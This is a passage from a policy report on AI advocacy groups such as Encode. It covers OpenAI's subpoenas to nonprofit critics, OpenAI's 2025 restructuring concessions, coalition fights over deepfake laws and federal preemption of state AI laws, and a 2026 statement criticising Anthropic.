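OpenAI had accused Musk of harassing it and was gathering evidence for its defence and counterclaims. In early August 2025 it served subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents, on Encode and on Calvin personally, according to Krietzberg (2025) in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*. Calvin said a sheriff's deputy came to his door as he and his wife sat down to dinner. On 19 August someone came to Johnston's home in Oklahoma with a similar demand, according to Field (2025) in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*. OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025).

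OpenAI's nine requests to Calvin appear in full in a blog post by thezvi, in *OpenAI #15*. Most concerned Musk, including any role he had in founding or funding Encode and any contact over his bid to buy OpenAI. Some also covered Meta and the Future of Life Institute, one of Encode's funders. But three requests went well beyond Musk:

- a list of all Encode's funders, with the amount and date of every contribution
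- all documents and communications about OpenAI's governance or structure
- all documents and communications about SB 53, which the California legislature was then debating

OpenAI also asked Johnston for all of The Midas Project's funding sources and everything the group had on OpenAI's governance, but not for documents on SB 53. Johnston said this amounted to asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office, partner organisation and former employee he had spoken to about the restructuring. The Midas Project received an identical subpoena.

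Both men denied that Musk funded them. Calvin wrote that Musk "doesn't fund us, and we've never spoken to him", and Johnston said that if asked about Musk's money, he would happily have answered "man I wish". Calvin's lawyers objected to handing over his private communications, and Calvin said OpenAI never replied. He kept quiet until October, after Newsom had signed SB 53, because he did not want to distract from the bill.

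Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that subpoenas were a routine step. He said Encode had taken Musk's side in court without fully disclosing its funders, so OpenAI wanted to know whether competitors were behind it. He also said that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53, that lawyers normally first ask for "all" documents and then narrow the request, and that the process server had phoned Calvin in advance to arrange a time. Kwon said The Midas Project had campaigned in support of Musk's opposition to the restructuring.

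Michael Page, a former litigator and OpenAI employee who had worked on the Not For Private Gain letter, disputed this. He pointed out that filing an amicus brief did not make Encode a party to the case. Three of the other subpoenaed groups, including The Midas Project, had not filed one, but all had campaigned against the restructuring. Page also said Encode's brief had already answered the funding question. That goes too far, since Encode had disclosed only that nobody else paid for the brief, and Kwon was asking about its funding in general.

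OpenAI had a reasonable case for asking about Musk, and even Page accepted that it could seek relevant information if its requests were narrow. The request about SB 53 was much harder to justify because it covered documents that had nothing to do with Musk. Calling the request standard language does little to justify it, because a small nonprofit still has to pay lawyers to get a broad request narrowed, and Calvin said Encode had three full-time employees at the time.

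Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great", adding that he was possibly risking his career. Calvin also said a magistrate judge had criticised how OpenAI had gathered evidence for the Musk case. As he described it, the criticism was general, so it doesn't settle whether the subpoena to Encode was lawful.

OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary was less diplomatic than Kwon. The Decoder quotes her as saying the groups "duck, dodge, bob, and weave" when asked who funds them.

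### The restructuring of October 2025

OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025. Bonta and Jennings agreed not to object after securing 20 concessions. The comparison below comes from Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), which Hedley, Whitmer, Calvin and lawyer Vivian Dong signed.

| Safeguard | Before | December 2024 proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
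| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only for safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit control | Full management control | None | Approval of safety and security decisions; power to appoint and remove the company's directors |
| Majority of independent directors | Yes | Not required | Yes |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Promise to stop competing and assist a safer project | Yes | No by default | Yes, through OpenAI's Charter |
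| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the cap | About 9–19%, without profits above the cap | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares if the company grows enough |

The most important gain is that a committee of the nonprofit can halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. OpenAI must also give the attorneys general regular briefings and 21 days' notice before it narrows the nonprofit's rights.

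The weak point is who holds these powers. With one exception, the same directors sat on both boards, so the nonprofit's directors were largely overseeing themselves. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that the overlap remained in 2026. The directors also have a reason to favour speed over caution, because the nonprofit has a right to extra shares only if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years.

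Not For Private Gain called the result "a substantial improvement" on the original proposal, though still contrary to OpenAI's mission. Public Citizen, a consumer group, called it "impermissible".

Several of the concessions resemble what Encode and its co-authors had asked for. In May they wanted a certificate that put the mission first, and the attorneys general obtained one that does so only on safety and security. They wanted the nonprofit to be able to fire directors, and it now can, although other shareholders can also remove some directors by a two-thirds vote. OpenAI's Charter also survived, which a lawyer in Jennings's office called "one of the key concessions". The campaign failed to keep the profit caps or the nonprofit's right to govern AGI.

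The resemblance does not prove influence. Both attorneys general had taken an interest in the restructuring before the April letter, and they had their own lawyers. They were also hearing from the California coalition, while Musk's lawsuit put separate pressure on OpenAI. Altman's mention of civic leaders suggests outside criticism mattered, but he didn't say whose. Encode can reasonably claim to have contributed detailed legal proposals to a successful effort. It would be hard to show that the attorneys general would have settled for less without those proposals.

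### Conciliation and watchdog work

After Calvin's account spread widely online, Encode published a surprisingly gentle statement. It said that it was reasonable for OpenAI to worry about collusion, that the company wanted to be "a force for good", and that people criticised it "disproportionately". 80,000 Hours suggested to Revanur that the statement looked like appeasement by a badly shaken organisation.

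Revanur agreed that the episode had been stressful. Encode had worried that its private texts and its conversations with legislators would leak. But she said she had wanted to expose the incident without ruling out future cooperation, because Encode would meet OpenAI's lobbyists over every state bill. The statement had also said OpenAI's conduct fell well below the standards it should hold itself to.

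Part of the statement was consistent with what Encode had already said. Calvin had written that if OpenAI had asked only about Encode's funders and contacts with Musk, "maybe you could argue it was in good faith". The remark about disproportionate criticism was a bigger concession, especially from an organisation that had spent months criticising OpenAI.

Revanur thinks later events proved her right. She says relations with OpenAI have improved and points to its support for the Illinois audit law. But she also gives other reasons for the company's change of position, including pressure from its employees and the failure of its earlier political strategy. A friendly statement may have made conversations easier, but by her account it probably contributed little to the change.

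Johnston was much less forgiving. He speculated that OpenAI wanted to "map out who they needed to buy off" or to bury its critics in paperwork while the attorneys general made their decision. This fits the role of his organisation, The Midas Project, which lists countering "corporate propaganda" among its tasks and can do that without OpenAI's cooperation. Encode has more to lose from a lasting quarrel because it often needs OpenAI to accept a bill, or at least oppose it less strongly.

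## Where do youth, civil-rights and existential-risk advocates agree and differ?

Encode's allies disagree about how to treat OpenAI and about which dangers matter most. They have still worked together on laws against sexual deepfakes and on stopping Congress from overriding state AI laws. Encode helped lead both efforts with Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), whose president, Brad Carson, is a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma.

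### Deepfakes

In February 2024 the Future of Life Institute launched a Campaign to Ban Deepfakes. The institute's *Protecting Against Deepfakes* lists the AI safety group ControlAI, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women and Encode among the campaign's supporters. The institute wanted deepfakes banned at every stage of production and distribution. Above all, it wanted the law to hold developers accountable if their models made deepfakes possible. That principle would also suit groups worried about extinction, because it could apply to developers whose models helped someone build a weapon.

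Encode and ARI made a narrower request that December, leading a letter from more than 30 organisations that urged House leaders to pass two bills on sexual deepfakes already passed by the Senate. The TAKE IT DOWN Act would set criminal penalties and require platforms to create a process for removing such images. The DEFIANCE Act would let victims sue. Encode listed signatories as varied as the anti-sexual-violence organisation RAINN, the consumer group Public Citizen, the conservative American Principles Project and a software industry association. Encode and ARI also started a petition, and Carson warned Congress not to miss its chance "like they missed the boat on social media".

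The House passed neither bill before the session ended. Senators reintroduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and it became law in May 2025. The letter may have helped in the House, but it can't have influenced the first Senate vote, which came earlier. The Act puts duties on platforms and on people who publish the images, so the institute did not get the developer liability it wanted.

### The fight over preemption

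In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. A bipartisan group of 260 state lawmakers from all 50 states wrote to Congress asking it to drop the moratorium. Encode applauded the letter and argued almost entirely from present harms. Its vice president of public policy, Adam Billen, cited deepfake pornography and scams against older people. He did not mention catastrophic risk, although Encode was working on SB 53 that year. The Senate rejected the moratorium 99 to 1.

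Supporters of preemption soon tried again. President Trump called for "one Federal Standard" in November 2025 and signed an executive order against state AI laws a month later (Jung, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, 2026). Civil-rights organisations objected in a joint statement that the order would undermine states' ability to protect their residents from harm (Lawyers' Committee, 2025). The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

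In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the next attempt, a draft of the Great American AI Act. For three years it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use them. In return, large developers would have had to publish safety frameworks similar to those in SB 53, with penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

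As written, the draft threatened the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois more than it threatened rules against discrimination, which mostly concern how AI is used. Groups with other priorities still opposed it. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026) called it "a disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating". Some opponents thought its effects would be broader than its wording suggested. Carson said it would turn the existing floor for state laws into "a federal ceiling", and ARI ran advertisements in Trahan's home state. The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the draft's attention to loss of control but opposed preemption.

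By December Trahan had a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, that left stronger state laws in place. Two other new proposals on frontier AI did the same. Hashim, Irwin and Ford described them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) as "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". One of the two, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require government approval before a company released an advanced model, much as Encode and the Future of Life Institute had asked in their 2023 licensing letter.

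Encode contributed to the preemption fights mainly by organising allies. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that Billen runs monthly coordination calls for hundreds of them, including family-first conservatives, bereaved mothers, Nashville singers and Hollywood actors. She doubts that they would all have found each other without this work. That is plausible for singers and safety researchers, but less so for state lawmakers, who had their own reasons to resist losing power to Washington.

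Revanur also said that such a mixed group holds together because people with very different goals are much easier to rally against "a common enemy" than in support of the same thing. Industry groups and the White House, on the other side, have had the harder job because they have to agree on a federal law to replace the state ones.

Encode does not oppose preemption in all circumstances. Revanur said that opponents would not negotiate unless Congress offered "something stronger than what already exists". She wants, among other things, more resources for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI models. But allies could disagree about what counts as stronger. A strict law on catastrophic risk might satisfy Encode even if it overrode state protections that civil-rights groups care about more. Revanur says no offer so far has been good enough to draw away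 any key part of the coalition.

### Which harms come first?

More than 90 organisations launched the People's AI Action Plan in July 2025 in response to the Trump administration's AI plan. Their announcement, which the AI Now Institute published, is about harms that people already suffer. They object to AI in "coercive and high-stakes settings like immigration and policing", in hospitals and at work, and to pollution from data centres. "AI is already harming workers, consumers, and communities," said J.B. Branch of Public Citizen. Encode started from much the same position in 2020.

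Revanur now puts catastrophic risk first. She told 80,000 Hours that she is extremely concerned about biological weapons, and that the president elected in 2028 might be in charge during an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly improves itself. Encode still cares about job loss and children's safety, and looks for candidates who have ambitious plans on both and also take catastrophic risk seriously. She said this combination had been "hard to find so far".

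Youth advocates don't all take one side. Encode's North Carolina chapter kept working on surveillance after its founder changed focus, while Design It For Us, which grew out of anger at social media, joined Encode in supporting a law on catastrophic risk. Both can cite the SB 53 letter's comparison with social media, which is a good reason to act early but doesn't show which harm to tackle first.

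### Which remedy?

Encode's preferred remedies are transparency and audits. Revanur described the method as taking "something that a couple of labs are already voluntarily doing" and writing it into law for the whole industry. Companies can hardly call a rule unworkable if their competitors already follow it. But the law then lags behind what the most cautious companies will accept. Revanur replies that politics is about "sequencing", and that Encode will push for more aggressive measures if the risks grow.

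The Future of Life Institute wants to go much further. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that outperforms humans at almost all mental work. The ban would stay until scientists broadly agreed that such a system would be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supported building it. An audit law lets a company keep building as long as it follows its own plan. The two are compatible, and the institute registered its support for SB 53, but they conflict if legislators treat an audit law as all the regulation that is needed.

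Civil-rights groups tend to want rules about how AI is used. An anti-discrimination rule applies to an employer, landlord or court that uses software to make decisions about people, however small the program. SB 53 applies only to developers of very large models, so it would not cover the bail software that led Revanur to found Encode. Some groups would also ban certain uses. The People's AI Action Plan announcement says that affected communities should be able to decide "that some AI technologies are never used at all".

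Economic Security Project is more concerned with who owns AI and who benefits from it, which is why its California affiliate wanted public computing. Astral Codex Ten reported that "someone made some kind of deal" to combine that proposal with the safety rules in SB 1047. Such deals are possible because the remedies rarely contradict each other. One bill can include both a public computing cluster and a safety audit, although the governor or budget limits may later force a choice between them.

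### How far to bargain with companies?

Encode wants companies to see it as a "good faith" critic, which is partly why it answered OpenAI's subpoenas with a gentle statement. But it will not negotiate over everything, as a dispute about children's safety showed.

In January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, merged their rival proposals for a California ballot initiative on children and AI. OpenAI dropped it the following month. Encode and the children's group Fairplay called the initiative "ill-conceived" in a joint statement published on 12 February, and promised to oppose any bill that copied it (Fairplay, 2026). They said "we cannot have industry writing its own rules" on protecting children.

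They did not mention Common Sense Media, perhaps out of tact towards an ally that had signed Encode's letters on both deepfakes and SB 53. Still, one children's group thought a joint measure with OpenAI was worth having, and another was glad to see it fail. Encode's own position seems to depend on who writes the rules. A few months later it welcomed OpenAI's support for the Illinois audit bill, which legislators had written.

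The Center for AI Safety, the research nonprofit linked to Encode's former co-sponsor, took a much harder line with Anthropic. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the center promoted a statement that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" (*Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*, 2026). *The MisAnthropic Statement*, as its organisers called it, accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI that the company itself warns could escape human control. It also accuses the company of weakening its safety pledges and says it "lobbied for self-serving regulation". The statement gathered more than 1,000 signatures within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks in *AISN #86* (2026).

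The statement doesn't name the regulation. The charge is still awkward for Encode, because Anthropic supported the Illinois law that Encode counts among its successes. A group that needs votes in a state legislature has much more reason to welcome a large company's support than a group trying to change how investors and the public see that company.

### Who signed what

The table compares Encode, its main allies and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights. "Not listed" refers to the launch lists of the People's AI Action Plan and the statement on Anthropic, and to the logos on the website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Only individuals signed the statement on Anthropic, so that column shows whether an organisation's leaders signed it. A question mark means a signature is unconfirmed.

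| Organisation | People's AI Action Plan (2025) | Statement on Superintelligence (2025) | Pro-Human AI Declaration (2026) | Statement on Anthropic (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encode | Not listed | ? | Not listed | Not listed |
| Center for AI Safety | Not listed | ? | Not listed | Led it; Dan Hendrycks signed |
| Economic Security Project | Signed | ? | Signed | Not listed |
| Secure AI Project | Not listed | ? | Not listed | Not listed |
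| Future of Life Institute | Not listed | Published it | Signed | Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre and Jason Van Beek signed |
| The Midas Project | Not listed | ? | Not listed | Tyler Johnston signed |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Not listed | ? | Not listed | Not listed |
| Leadership Conference | Not listed | ? | Not listed | Not listed |

An organisation may be absent for reasons other than disagreement. It may not have received an invitation, or it may prefer to spend its time on particular bills, as Encode usually does. The Leadership Conference's absence is weak evidence of a disagreement with Encode, because its head, Maya Wiley, had endorsed *AI 2030*.

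Economic Security Project joined the People's AI Action Plan alongside the Lawyers' Committee and the Pro-Human AI Declaration alongside the Future of Life Institute, so it has allies among both civil-rights and existential-risk advocates. The declaration also attracted teachers, trade unionists, Christian groups and Design It For Us, which shows that a broad coalition can agree on positive aims if they are general enough. The institute summarises the declaration as saying that AI should serve humanity and "not the reverse".

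The statement on Anthropic fits Revanur's point about common enemies better, because its signatories included three people who seem unlikely to agree on a bill. Hendrycks signed it, as did Émile Torres, a fierce critic of the movement that worries about existential risk, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI to develop faster.

### Would these alliances turn AI safety into an anti-AI movement?

Unions, including the Iron Workers, and more than 180 artists backed SB 1047, according to *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Dean Ball, the critic who had noticed Encode's recruitment of actors for the bill, thought such alliances were a mistake. In Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, written the day after the veto, he argued that the actors liked anything that "hurts AI". He warned that if AI safety advocates allied with them,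 with unions and with campaigners against disinformation, the AI safety movement could become "just another generic left-wing cause".

Ball admitted that this might work politically but objected to the laws it would produce. He expected many rules about individual uses of AI that would make businesses file paperwork whenever they tried something new, whether or not it was dangerous. He also thought the country would lose a group that was worried about AI but broadly in favour of science and technology. He suggested splitting SB 1047 into smaller bills on audits, whistleblowers or transparency, and looking for a compromise on each.

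Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replied that allies do not have to agree on everything. He pointed out that SB 1047's supporters had already weakened the bill and that large technology companies had ignored the concessions. He said Ball needed to show that some hidden group of opponents would accept a slightly weaker bill.

SB 53 showed that Ball and Alexander were each partly right. Newsom signed a narrower bill about transparency and whistleblowers, much as Ball had recommended, but trade groups still fought it, as Alexander would have predicted. Encode kept building the kind of broad alliance that Ball feared, but the law did not fill up with rules about voice cloning or jobs. Encode's partners supported a bill about catastrophic risk without getting much of their own agenda into it.

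Ball's warning applies more strongly to the preemption fights. To keep that coalition together, Encode has to defend the states' right to regulate AI in general, so a win would protect both SB 53 and the rules about uses that Ball considers wasteful.

80,000 Hours raised a similar worry with Revanur, without naming Ball, that a broad coalition might dilute what Encode is trying to achieve. She replied that Encode keeps "very clear internal bright lines around what we will and won't support". When a partner asks it to back a child-safety bill, for example, Nathan Calvin checks how far the bill would restrict free speech, which Revanur says Encode values as much as child safety. She also said that partners who have been through several campaigns with Encode trust it enough to call and ask about a clause they dislike rather than attack it, and that they often change their minds.

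The free-speech limit is serious, because Encode could lose the support of the children's groups it relies on most. But Revanur did not name a bill that Encode had refused to support, and outsiders cannot check an internal limit. The limit also covers only what Encode signs, whereas Ball was worried about the whole movement. Trust between partners helps settle quarrels over wording, but it would help less if Congress offered one partner what it wanted in a way that hurt another.

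Hostility to AI has also grown for reasons that have little to do with Encode. Revanur mentioned viral campaign advertisements against data centres and candidates' proposals on job losses. She expects politicians to emerge who are "way more adversarial to the industry" than Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, and thinks companies would be wise to cooperate with moderate regulators before then. On this view, a general anti-AI movement is coming regardless of what Encode does, and companies have reason to prefer Encode's bills to what that movement would demand.
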